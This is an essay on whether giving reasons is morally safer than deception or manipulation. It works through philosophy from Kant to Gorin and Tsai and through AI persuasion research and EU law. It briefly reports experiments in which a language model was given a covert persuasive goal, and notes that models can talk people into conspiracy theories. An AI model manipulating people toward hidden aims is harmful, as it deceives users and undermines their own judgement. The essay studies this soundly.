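# Is Rational Argument a Harmless Form of Persuasion Compared with Deception?

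## What rational persuasion, manipulation and deception are

Rational persuasion is changing another person's mind by giving them reasons. Philosophers usually discuss it alongside deception, manipulation and coercion, and usually treat it as the innocent one. On this view, someone who hears only reasons can still weigh them and decide for themselves, so the persuader has done nothing wrong. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, observe that writers who take this view seldom define rational persuasion. This matters because some definitions make the view almost trivially true, while others leave it open to counterexamples.

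An invented example shows how the kinds of influence differ. An engineer has inspected a town's old road bridge and wants the town to vote for a new one. She is the persuader, the one who tries to change a belief or a choice, and the townspeople are her listeners. She could give any of three speeches, and the vote may well be the same after each. In the first, she says that a crack runs through one of the main beams, knowing that there is no crack. In the second, she reports only the true findings that favour her case: the bridge is seventy years old, the joints are rusting, and it carries twice the traffic its builders planned for. She leaves out the load test, which the bridge passed easily, and a repair that would cost a tenth of the price of a new bridge. In the third, she presents every finding, including the load test and the repair, and argues soundly that a new bridge is still the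 better buy because it should last a century, while the repair would have to be repeated every four years.

### Coercion, deception and manipulation

Coercion is the easiest of these to tell apart from argument. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Force acts on the body, as when someone locks another person up. A threat puts a person in a situation where they have to do something to avoid harm, as when a robber demands their money or their life. If the mayor told the town's employees that they would lose their jobs unless they voted for the bridge, they might change their votes without changing their opinion of it.

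Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. The engineer who invents a crack does this by lying. The traditional definition of a lie, which *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out, has four parts: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Lying and deceiving therefore come apart. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, though it has deceived no one. And a speaker can deceive without lying, because on the traditional definition a statement that the speaker believes is no lie, whatever false conclusion the speaker hopes the listener will draw from it. Paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, works this way. (Some philosophers reject the traditional definition and count any statement made in order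 to deceive as a lie.)

Silence is harder to classify. The abstract of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article mentions that philosophers disagree over whether deception has to create a false belief or can also consist in keeping someone from a true one. If keeping someone from a true belief is enough, the engineer deceives the town simply by not mentioning the load test. If it isn't, she deceives people only if the rust and the traffic figures lead them to believe something false, such as that the bridge is about to fail, and she meant them to.

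Manipulation has no agreed definition, but most accounts start from the idea that it gets around or impairs a person's reasoning. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, calls the most popular version the "bypass or subvert" view and finds an early statement of it in the philosopher Lawrence Stern, who held that a manipulator either avoids the listener's rational capacities or engages them in a way that makes them work badly. Whispering messages to someone who is falling asleep would bypass reason, while presenting evidence of a correlation as evidence of a cause would subvert it. Cohen thinks the view covers a surprising range of cases but is wrong, mainly because so much blameless influence also bypasses reason, such as smiling at a clerk or dressing well for a job interview. An engineer who wears a good suit to the town meeting hopes to make an impression that has nothing to do with engineering,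 yet hardly anyone would say she was manipulating the town.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts rival accounts of manipulation roughly into those that see it as bypassing or undermining reason, those that see it as trickery, and those that see it as pressure short of coercion. Each has trouble with cases that another explains well. The trickery account fits Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone and hides nothing. Cohen concludes that "manipulation" refers to a loose cluster of features with no sharp boundary.

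*Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes the typology that dominates bioethics, in which manipulation is everything between rational persuasion and coercion. The meaning of manipulation then depends on the meaning of rational persuasion, and the more narrowly rational persuasion is defined, the more of ordinary life counts as manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* points out that if manipulation in this sense were absolutely wrong, no influence except rational persuasion would ever be legitimate, which few people would accept.

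### Two definitions of rational persuasion

Mitchell and Douglas say that one person has rationally persuaded another if four conditions all hold. They find it plausible that each condition is also necessary, but they do not insist on this and their argument does not need it.

1. The persuader brings it about that the listener adopts some attitude, such as the belief that the town needs a new bridge.
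2. The persuader does so only by giving the listener reasons for that attitude. Hypnosis fails this condition. So do bribes and threats, which create a new practical motive for adopting the attitude. Only an explicit statement of a reason counts as giving it, so a hidden flash of a smoker's lungs in a film would fail as well, even though smoking does damage lungs.
3. The listener adopts the attitude on the basis of recognising at least some of those reasons. Mitchell and Douglas imagine a caller who tells a woman that her old phone is insecure. She does not care about privacy, but she notices how poor the sound is and decides to buy a new phone. The call changed her mind and the caller's reasons did not, so this is not rational persuasion.
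4. The persuader intends all of the above. A remark that happens to convince someone is not an act of persuasion.

In the second condition, Mitchell and Douglas use "reason" to mean a fact that actually counts in favour of the attitude. A false or irrelevant claim is not a reason, even if it appears to count in favour. Telling someone that a glass of poison is water gives them no reason to drink it. But weak evidence is still a reason, and so is expert testimony. A meteorologist who announces rain gives her audience some evidence of rain just by announcing it.

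On this account, inventing the crack is not rational persuasion, because there is no crack to count in favour of a new bridge. One might object that a trusted engineer's saying so is itself a fact, and evidence for the town, much like the meteorologist's announcement. The poison example shows that Mitchell and Douglas do not mean to count lies as rational persuasion, though their remark about testimony leaves a little room for it. The speech with all the findings is rational persuasion, provided that the reasons are what convince the town. So is the speech with the selected findings, because the age, the rust and the traffic are facts that count in favour of a new bridge, and they change the town's mind, as the engineer intends. Mitchell and Douglas accept that, on their account, someone who spreads only genuine but very one-sided evidence against human-caused climate change is also engaged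 in rational persuasion.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion as AI output that is likely to convince people and does so by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Arguments in a language or jargon the audience cannot follow do not qualify, however good they are. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group at Google DeepMind, gives a stricter definition as a contrast for measuring how far AI models manipulate people. It also requires relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, but adds that rational persuasion must rely on transparent goals, respect the person's autonomy, leave room for reflection, and succeed only if the evidence withstands the person's rational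 scrutiny.

It is not clear whether the engineer's selected findings meet the 2026 definition. She may be open about wanting a new bridge, which would make her goal transparent, but the town does not know that she has held back the load test. Her evidence also withstands whatever scrutiny the town can give it, but only because the town lacks the finding that would tell most against her. The requirement most likely to exclude her speech is probably respect for autonomy, but it is unclear from the definition whether silence about a finding breaches that requirement. In an experiment close to her case, Akbulut and colleagues gave a language model a covert goal, told it not to invent misinformation or deceive, and still treated the result as a test of harmful manipulation. Unlike the model's goal, however, hers need not be hidden.

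The choice between the definitions affects what we can learn by asking whether rational persuasion is harmless. If respecting autonomy is part of what the term means, then rational persuasion always respects autonomy, but only by definition, and this tells us nothing about actual arguments. We still have to ask which speeches, with their omissions and their timing, count as rational persuasion. Allen Wood, whom *The Ethics of Manipulation* quotes, warns against definitions that already contain a moral verdict, such as murder as "wrongful homicide", and Kiener reports a long argument over whether a threat has to be illegitimate to count as coercion. *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* similarly suggests that persuasion looks unproblematic in health campaigns because the usual definition leaves out many messages that people would ordinarily call persuasive.

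The stricter definition is reasonable for researchers who want to detect manipulation, because it gives them a clear opposite to compare it with. Akbulut and colleagues also say that they are not commenting on when rational persuasion may cause harm. But the thinner sense is more useful for finding out whether argument can harm. In this sense, rational persuasion is changing someone's mind only by openly giving reasons that the person recognises and acts on. This covers the selected findings and leaves open whether the engineer did wrong.

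The thinner sense has its own drawback because it makes the critic's case too easy. If telling half the truth can count as rational persuasion, it is unsurprising that some rational persuasion is wrongful, and a defender may fairly reply that the fault lies in what was left out. The speech with all the findings is a better test. It meets Mitchell and Douglas's standard, and it also meets that of Akbulut and colleagues if the engineer is open about what she wants and gives people time to think. A critic who could find fault with that speech would have shown a problem with argument itself rather than with leaving things out.

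### Wrongs, harms and three meanings of "harmless"

A pro tanto wrong is an act that is wrong in one respect and so needs a justification, though it may be right all things considered. Mitchell and Douglas describe such an act as impermissible unless a stronger opposing reason defeats that verdict. *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Someone who holds that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong can agree that the interrogator should do this, but will add that he should have used an honest method if one would have worked as well. Similarly, if the old bridge really were about to collapse and the town would not listen to evidence, the engineer's lie might be justified and still be something she would have done better to avoid. With a merely prima facie wrong, the presumption against the act can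 disappear and leave nothing to regret, as with a feint in a football match.

Another distinction is between process harm, which lies in the way one person influences another, and outcome harm, which follows from what the listener then believes or does. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation does process harm, to a person's autonomy or to the integrity of their thinking, and that rational persuasion does none, though either can do outcome harm. In their examples of rational persuasion leading to harm, one person takes good advice about healthy eating and develops an eating disorder, and another follows sound reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does process harm, while outcome harm depends on whether it succeeds and on whether the change goes against the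 person's interests. They point out that the European Union's AI Act is based mainly on outcomes, since it bans manipulative techniques only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

The engineer's selected findings fit this scheme badly. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking, which includes leaving out relevant information, under a mechanism that they think carries some inherent process harm. Yet each finding she reports is a relevant fact of the kind their definition of rational persuasion requires. They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid research on exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

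Wronging someone is also different from harming them. Many people think a doctor who tricks a patient into a treatment that works has wronged the patient, even though the patient ends up better off. Persuasion can also leave someone worse off without wronging them, as with the advice about the child's meal.

The claim that rational persuasion is harmless can mean at least three things: that it never wrongs the listener, that it wrongs the listener less than deception does, or that it leads to no bad results. The claim about results is the weakest, and the example of the allergic child is enough to refute it. That example doesn't refute the claim that rational persuasion never wrongs the listener, but a single wrongful argument would. The comparison with deception could still hold even if quite a few arguments were wrongful, so long as lying would have been worse. A fair comparison keeps the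 listener, the subject and the aim the same, and the stakes roughly the same. An engineer who argues soundly for a bridge that bankrupts the town may do far more damage than one who lies about the price of the paint, but that difference has more to do with the stakes than with the method of persuasion.

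## The case that rational argument is harmless

Defenders of rational persuasion usually claim that a listener who changes her mind for good reasons has no complaint against the person who gave them, while a listener who believed a lie does. Few claim that rational persuasion always turns out well. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, state the common opinion that persuading someone is almost always acceptable and coercing someone almost never is. The arguments for this opinion come from moral philosophy and the theory of free speech, and a person could give up one of them and keep the rest.

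### The listener stays in control

Susser and colleagues describe rational persuasion as trying to influence someone by offering reasons that the person can evaluate. When the engineer tells the town about the rusting joints, anyone in the hall can ask how fast the rust is spreading, get a second opinion, or decide that the school roof matters more. Her speech changes votes only through her listeners' own judgements. Someone who finds her reasons poor can keep their opinion and lose nothing, unlike the employee whose job the mayor has threatened.

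Openness also matters. We are influenced all the time, and Susser and colleagues think we mostly don't feel manipulated because we can notice the influences and allow for them. Once the townspeople know that the engineer wants a new bridge, they can discount her enthusiasm. Nobody can discount an influence they haven't noticed, which is why Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. People who later learn they were manipulated feel "played", because they see that they didn't understand their own motives at the time. A person convinced by a good argument has no such discovery to make later.

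Lies, however, also leave room for scrutiny. In an example from the same article, someone who wants their partner to clean the house falsely says that a mother is coming to visit. The partner reasons well, but from a false belief. The partner could also have phoned the mother, just as the town could have sent someone under the bridge to look for the crack. If control meant only being free to examine a claim and reject it, people who are lied to would have quite a lot of control.

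So the defender has to say what a liar takes away that an honest arguer doesn't. Part of the answer is that checking has opposite effects in the two cases. The more carefully the town examines a sound argument, the better its grounds for accepting the conclusion, while a careful look at the beam would show that the story of the crack is false. But some lies and some true claims are impossible to check, so this can't be the whole answer, and the rest comes from Kant.

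### Using a person's reason and addressing it

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagines a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. Kant's principle is that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. The borrower breaks it because the lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is doing. This claim is stronger than saying that the lender would object if he knew. A lender who knew the promise was empty might refuse, or might give the money as a gift, but he could not lend it on the strength of the promise. The borrower's plan depends on the lender applying his judgement to false information, and in that sense the borrower treats the lender's reason as a tool.

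The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard developed this argument in her essay "The Right to Lie" (1986). She asks whether the other person can assent to what the agent is doing. People who face force or threats have no real chance to refuse, and people who hear a lie don't know what they would be agreeing to. Korsgaard concludes that, on Kant's principle, coercion and deception are the most basic ways of wronging another person. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, and many people who admire the rest of his ethics disagree with him about this. The case for rational persuasion requires only the weaker claim that lying is pro tanto wrong because the listener can't assent to it, and that arguing is not.

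One way to apply the test is to ask whether the persuasion would still work if the persuader announced what she was doing and why. The engineer could say that she is describing the joints because she wants the town to vote for a new bridge, and her argument would be as good as before, but she could not admit to making up the crack for the same reason. This is probably the clearest line a defender can draw between argument and deception, and it does not depend on whether anyone checks the facts. It also puts the speech with the selected findings on the side of deception, since an engineer who announced that she was leaving out a test result because it might change people's votes would be much less persuasive. So the Kantian argument does not defend everything that counts as rational persuasion in the thin sense.

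Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, comes closer than Kant's account of lying does to explaining what is right about giving reasons. He discusses paternalism, or interfering with people against their will for their own good. He imagines a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult child not to drink and is prepared to deceive the child. She might keep drinking from coming up as an option by choosing restaurants that serve no alcohol and changing the channel when advertisements appear. She might exaggerate the dangers. Or, if the child has already decided not to drink, she might conceal that a hard-drinking friend has called with an invitation. Cholbi thinks each trick takes over a different power: the power to see something as worth choosing, the power to weigh it against other things, and the power to carry out a decision. He considers hiding the invitation the least bad,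 because the mother shares her child's aim and only doubts that the child will achieve it.

If she had simply explained that the children of alcoholics are more likely to become problem drinkers, she would have left all of these powers with her child. Cholbi thinks that giving someone reasons in the sincere hope of persuading them expresses at least a minimal confidence in their judgement and gives them a chance to show it. But he treats the willingness to argue only as evidence of respect, because someone might choose argument just because it is more convenient than trickery. He also accepts the philosopher George Tsai's point that a person can offer perfectly good reasons at a moment or in a tone that shows mistrust. On Cholbi's view, then, arguing with someone is usually, though not always, a way of respecting them.

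### Argument as the opposite of manipulation

On the bypass-or-subvert view, manipulators avoid a listener's reason or make it work badly. Someone who gives good reasons and lets the listener assess them does neither, so rational persuasion looks innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two sources of the view's appeal. The first is that manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, so it is natural to suppose that manipulation works by some means other than reasons. The second is that the view fits the clearest imaginary cases, such as a subliminal advertisement that really could make people buy a drink.

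Several writers tie manipulation to the target's ignorance. The political theorist Alan Ware, in 1981, described manipulation as influence that its target does not know about or does not understand. Alan Strudler held in 2005 that it is manipulation to change a person's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. Susser and colleagues similarly describe manipulation as hidden influence. None of these accounts makes the engineer who presents all her findings a manipulator, since the townspeople know both that she is trying to persuade them and how.

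Medical ethicists apply a related idea in practice. They widely accept that a patient's consent is not valid if somebody manipulated the patient into giving it, and Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) contains one of the earliest long discussions of the matter. A surgeon who explains the risks and benefits of an operation is doing what valid consent requires. Yet even then, the surgeon's wording can affect the patient's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die.

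A surgeon who deliberately exploits the phrasing of the figure is no longer relying only on reasons. A defender does better to accept this than to reply that the surgeon has to phrase the figure somehow. The encyclopedia has a counterexample to this kind of reply. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so packed that passengers cannot help bumping into one another, and he uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He is not excused because some bumping was bound to happen.

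The bypass-or-subvert view may also be wrong about manipulation. Nagging and guilt trips are usually obvious, and people still call them manipulative. The philosopher Moti Gorin gives counterexamples in which a manipulator uses only good reasons. Even if the view is right, it shows only that argument isn't manipulation. To conclude that argument is innocent, a defender must also assume that there is no other way to wrong someone by changing their mind.

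### Who answers for what the listener does

Suppose the town builds the bridge after hearing all of the engineer's findings, and the cost ruins the town. The townspeople knew the price when they voted for the bridge, so it seems odd to blame the engineer as we would if she had lied about the price. Theories of free speech develop this idea in detail.

T. M. Scanlon's article "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972) proposed what he called the Millian principle, after John Stuart Mill. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* explains that, under this principle, two kinds of harm can never help to justify a legal restriction on expression. One is the harm people suffer by coming to believe something false because of what they heard. The other is the harm that follows when people act on what they heard, if the speaker contributed only by leading them to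 think the act worth doing.

Scanlon derived this principle from a view of legitimate government. A government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Autonomous people, in his sense, decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. They could not let the state keep arguments from them on the ground that the arguments might convince them, because the state would then control what they could consider in making up their own minds. The principle therefore limits the state's authority in order to protect audiences, and protects speakers indirectly.

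The second half of the principle depends on a distinction between pointing out reasons for an act and supplying the means. Scanlon thought the state could punish someone who hands out a recipe for nerve gas, though it could not punish mere advocacy. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout questions this distinction. If I tell a robber that a certain bank has poor security, I give him both a reason to choose that bank and some help in robbing it. It is also not obvious that I bear less responsibility for the robbery than the getaway driver.

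Strauss (1991), in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression*, proposed a narrower rule for American constitutional law, which he called the persuasion principle. As Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech* explains it, the principle forbids the government to suppress a speech because listeners might find it convincing, even if they would then do something hateful, harmful or against the law. Strauss thought that a government that suppresses speech for this reason wrongs its citizens much as a liar does, by controlling what they know in order to control what they do. He allowed that severe enough consequences could override the principle, and he did not extend it to false statements of fact.

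That last exclusion makes Strauss more useful than Scanlon for comparing argument with deception. The first half of the Millian principle covers false beliefs however the speaker produced them, so by itself it protects the liar as well as the honest arguer and can't show that one is better than the other.

Scanlon later gave up the theory, at least as a general one. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) calls his earlier appeal to autonomy a mistake. He argues that people use "autonomy" for too many things, including a capacity to decide well, a liberty that others should not interfere with, and responsibility for one's own beliefs. He also finds the principle implausibly broad. It would rule out banning false advertising on the ground that it misleads people, even though such bans may not harm anyone's interest in deciding for themselves and may even serve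 it.

He still accepts the principle for public discussion of how citizens should govern themselves, but for a different reason. He argues that people have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics, and that a government with the power to suppress political falsehoods would threaten that interest.

The new grounds are reasons to distrust censors, and someone could accept all of them and still think that a particular speaker had wronged her audience. The argument from responsibility now supports only a more modest claim. An informed adult's decision is her own, which relieves the person who argued for it of at least some responsibility. A liar cannot use her audience's decision as an excuse in this way, because her deception undermined it. But responsibility is not a fixed quantity, and the engineer and the town may both have some.

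### Whether argument favours those who are right

The arguments so far apply even when the persuader is wrong. Someone who honestly offers real but weak evidence for a false theory still leaves her listeners in control and treats them with respect. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2017) adds an argument about the effects of settling disputes by reasoning instead of by other means.

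Alexander calls debate an "asymmetric weapon", meaning one that works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Violence is symmetric, because a bad person's punches hurt as much as a good person's. Rhetoric and film-making are symmetric too. A health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both sides hire good film-makers, Alexander expects each to win about half the time, whatever the facts are. In a proper debate, the side that is right has an added advantage because it can find better evidence.

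He attaches conditions to this. Both people must want the conversation, treat each other as roughly equal in intelligence, stay on one question, and talk without an audience. He doubts that fully ideal conditions ever occur, and he expects progress to be slow even in good ones. When he published a case against voting for Donald Trump, several of Trump's supporters told him it had changed some of their views but not their votes. He compares the process to cognitive therapy, where patient and therapist spend months going over the evidence for a belief such as "everyone hates me" and sometimes test the belief.

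Alexander sees truth as a weak signal that becomes clear only when many people's errors cancel out. For example, if a thousand people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 52% chance of being right, the majority will be right about nine times in ten. But if they all take their view from the same speech, their errors no longer cancel, and the majority may be hardly more reliable than one person.

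Alexander also says that logic, done properly, can prove only true things. This holds for valid deductions from true premises, but people argue about bridges and elections by weighing evidence, and a selection of true evidence can support a false conclusion. His own essay contains an example from the journalist Tim Harford, in which tobacco companies funded accurate research into other causes of disease to draw attention away from smoking. So the advantage, where it exists, belongs to debates in which each side can point out what the other has omitted, and a single argument may not have it. In a later post he worried that reasoning may systematically favour the wrong answer on some questions, for instance when a traditional practice works for reasons that nobody can state.

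### Conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories

Some of the best evidence that factual argument can do people good comes from experiments with AI. In a 2024 *Science* study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. Some of them then had a three-round conversation with a language model instructed to talk them out of it by responding to that evidence with evidence of its own. Compared with participants who chatted about something else, their belief fell by about 16.5 percentage points, roughly a fifth of its original strength, and the effect was still there two months later.

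*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* tested argument against beliefs that might be harder to change with facts, because they are centuries old and often bound up with religious or political identity. The study was supported by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The researchers recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group talked with a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that tried to debunk the theory. Another talked with the same model about working from home. The third read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counter-arguments. The debunking conversations substantially reduced belief compared with the other conditions, and also improved attitudes to Jews among people whose attitudes had been unfavourable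 at the start.

The group that got only a warning is the most useful part of the design, because it makes it unlikely that people changed their minds merely because they learned that somebody disapproved. The ADL report also cites follow-up work in which the factual content of the model's replies accounted for most of the effect, and the effect persisted when people thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that people were responding to reasons, which is roughly what a defender of argument would hope to find.

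However, the experiments do not show that argument favours the truth. The researchers had the model argue against theories they had good grounds to think false. Neither study had a comparison group in which the model argued for a false theory, and later experiments have shown that a model can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

### The same view in European law

The European Union's AI Act separates permitted from prohibited influence in much the same way as the philosophers do. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm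 or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

The European Commission's guidelines on the article, from the same month, exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. They describe persuasion as transparent and respectful of autonomy. A persuasive system may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it should disclose its objectives, give relevant and accurate information, and help people evaluate that information and choose freely. An AI system that meets this description uses no forbidden technique, so the manipulation ban does not apply to it, however much harm follows from what people decide.

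This rule is workable for regulators, who need to know which products to investigate. But it includes respect for autonomy in the definition of persuasion, as Google DeepMind's stricter definition does, so it is not evidence that actual arguments are harmless. Researchers who study AI persuasion still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

### What the case needs to be true

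The defence works best for the engineer who presents everything, and it depends on her selecting her facts honestly. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) describes a historian who claims to set out the plain facts about a favourite figure but chooses only the flattering ones. McKenna thinks the historian may be engaging in rational persuasion and is clearly being manipulative. A reasonable standard for honest selection, in keeping with Kant's test, is that the persuader leaves out nothing she expects would change her listeners' minds. She can't be required to say everything, since an inspection report might run to hundreds of pages.

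The listeners also have to be able to judge what they hear. If nobody in town can tell a good load test from a bad one, their freedom to reject the engineer's reasons is of little use to them. How well people actually scrutinise arguments is a question for experiments. Poor scrutiny weakens the argument from control more than the argument from respect. Cholbi holds that we owe people deference as rational agents even when they reason imperfectly, so the engineer may still be right to argue with the townspeople instead of tricking them. She would then be respecting them even though they had little real control over what they came to believe.

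Most of the case concerns one speaker and one listener at a time, and whether the listener could refuse and the speaker treated her as a tool. Scanlon points out that audiences also have an interest in freedom from "noise", which many speakers can produce together without any of them wronging anybody. A single speaker could create a similar problem. If the engineer were so persuasive that every town in the country took her advice, they would all repeat her mistakes about bridges, even though listeners might have no complaint about how she argued.

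## How a sound argument can wrong the person who hears it

Some philosophers think a listener can have a complaint against a speaker who gives her only good reasons. The speaker may be manipulating her, treating her as incapable of making up her own mind, or arguing about something that is none of his business. If these philosophers are right, the engineer can tell the town the truth, reason well about it, and still wrong the people in the hall, depending on why she is speaking, whose decision it is, and how she regards them.

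### Manipulating someone with good reasons

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues against the view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. That view had seemed to show that rational persuasion isn't manipulation. For each possible meaning of "bypass" or "subvert", he looks for a case of manipulation that doesn't fit. He defines rational capacities as the abilities to revise beliefs logically, to judge options by one's own beliefs and values, to adjust these in response to new information, and to act on one's judgement of what there is most reason to do.

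Manipulation does not always bypass these capacities. A candidate who doubts that God exists might quote Scripture at his rallies to win over religious conservatives. He seems to be manipulating them, but he needs them to reason, because they have to infer that he is like them and that this is a reason to vote for him. A defender of the view would say that he subverts their reason instead of bypassing it, so Gorin next considers what subverting reason could mean.

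It might mean actively interfering with someone's reason by putting them into a state of mind where it cannot work properly. Officials do this when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. But Gorin's case *Futile Treatment* involves no such interference. Ms. Jackson is ninety and has at most six months to live. She insists on an expensive treatment for an ailment that does not threaten her life, and her doctor has already decided not to provide it. To avoid hurting her, he truthfully tells her the treatment's death rate instead of its survival rate, and she turns it down. He manipulates her, but only by exploiting a bias she already had.

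Her case fits a broader definition, on which a manipulator changes someone's behaviour through a process that stops their reason from doing its job of helping them achieve their own ends. Ms. Jackson wanted every chance of better health, and the doctor's phrasing led her away from it. Gorin answers this definition with a case called *Lucrative Suicide*. After long reflection, Jacques has concluded that without God his life would be meaningless and not worth living. He believes in God, so he goes on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, hoping he will kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over, accepts them, and kills himself. Given his convictions, he acted rationally, and James did nothing to stop him from thinking clearly.

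One could reply that reason's larger job is to guide people towards what they really have good reason to do. Jacques was presumably wrong that a life without God is not worth living, so his reason failed him in this sense. The philosopher Claudia Mills similarly holds that a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin extends this view to include a manipulator who, like James, exploits a bad reason that the listener already accepts.

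Gorin then offers two cases against even this version. In *Trust Me*, a man plans to tell an acquaintance an outrageous lie in two months. So that she will believe it, he spends that time giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and claims she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In *Global Warming*, a presidential candidate called Green wants office only to cut greenhouse gases, but knows she can't win if she makes this her central promise. She asks polling experts what voters care about, adopts the popular policies, argues well for them and wins. She then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may even have been right. In both cases people do what they have good reason to do, and for those reasons, yet someone has still manipulated them.

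Gorin concludes that people can use good reasons and sound arguments manipulatively, but he says only that giving good reasons can be morally problematic to the extent that manipulation is. He doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, even pro tanto. For example, he finds no wrong in a doctor manipulating a severely depressed patient by phrasing the odds to help her reach the decision that fits her own considered judgement.

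*Trust Me* and *Global Warming* are less damaging to rational persuasion than they look, because in both the listeners are mistaken about the persuader. The woman thinks her adviser is being open with her, and Green's voters do not know what she plans to do first. Gorin points out that the woman had good reason to trust her adviser, who was helping her and never lied to her. But he kept his plan from her, and she would have trusted him less if she had known it. Both cases look like deception about the speaker's intentions, carried out through honest arguments about other things. A defender of argument can condemn them with Kant's test, since neither persuader could have announced what they were doing. *Lucrative Suicide* is harder to explain away, because James could admit that he stands to inherit and his arguments about God would be no weaker.

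### Whether only the motive is bad

An obvious objection is that James is wicked but his argument was good, so perhaps there was nothing wrong with the influence itself. A philosophy lecturer with no interest in the money could have said the same things to Jacques, who would have reasoned in the same way. Kant's shopkeeper is a similar case. He charges everyone the same fair price, even a child, and although he earns no moral credit because he does it for the good of his business, he has not cheated anyone.

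Gorin's discussion of Mills suggests a reply. Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and she thinks this explains why manipulators use bad ones. Gorin notices that a good reason may sometimes work better. A manipulator who uses a good reason cares only that it works, and it is an accident that it also justifies the conclusion. James, for example, would have used a fallacy if it had worked better on Jacques.

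James's motive affects Jacques because it determines which reasons Jacques hears. A cousin who cared whether the suicide was justified would also have questioned the belief that life without God is not worth living. James doesn't question it because his plan depends on it, and this omission also breaks the rule of honest selection.

The reply is weaker when the motive makes no difference to what the persuader says. Suppose the engineer wants the bridge mainly to see her name on it, but presents every finding because she expects another engineer to check her report. The townspeople hear what they would have heard from someone with purer motives. We might think less of her, but it is hard to say what they have lost.

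An interest in what works is also not manipulative in itself. Lawyers, campaigners and charities all choose their arguments partly by what will move an audience, and so does an engineer who begins with the rusting joints because people remember rust. A more reasonable test is whether the persuader would give up an argument that still worked on learning that it was unsound, as an honest advocate would and James would not.

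### Giving reasons out of distrust

George Tsai objects to some rational persuasion even when the persuader has no hidden motive. Galley's doctoral dissertation *The Ethics of Persuasion* (2026), which largely defends persuasion, quotes and discusses a case from Tsai's article "Rational Persuasion as Paternalism" (2014). Claire has offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy. Her father, Peter, doubts that she will consider everything she should, and thinks that philosophy would be a serious mistake. She has a month to decide, but he comes to her that same evening with income statistics, placement data, labour market forecasts and testimonials about how women fare in each profession. He makes it clear that he wants her to choose law, and he is not open to her changing his mind.

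According to Tsai, as Galley explains him, giving reasons is paternalistic if the persuader distrusts the listener's ability to gather and weigh evidence for her own good, conveys this distrust to her, and intrudes on her deliberation. Peter conveys distrust by hurrying, since Claire had plenty of time to look up the figures herself. He also intrudes, though less obviously, since she is free to ignore everything he brings. Tsai thinks that on questions such as what sort of life to lead, people need a chance to find and weigh the reasons for themselves, at least at first, or the decision is less fully their own. After that evening, Claire can hardly think about law school without thinking about her father's case for it.

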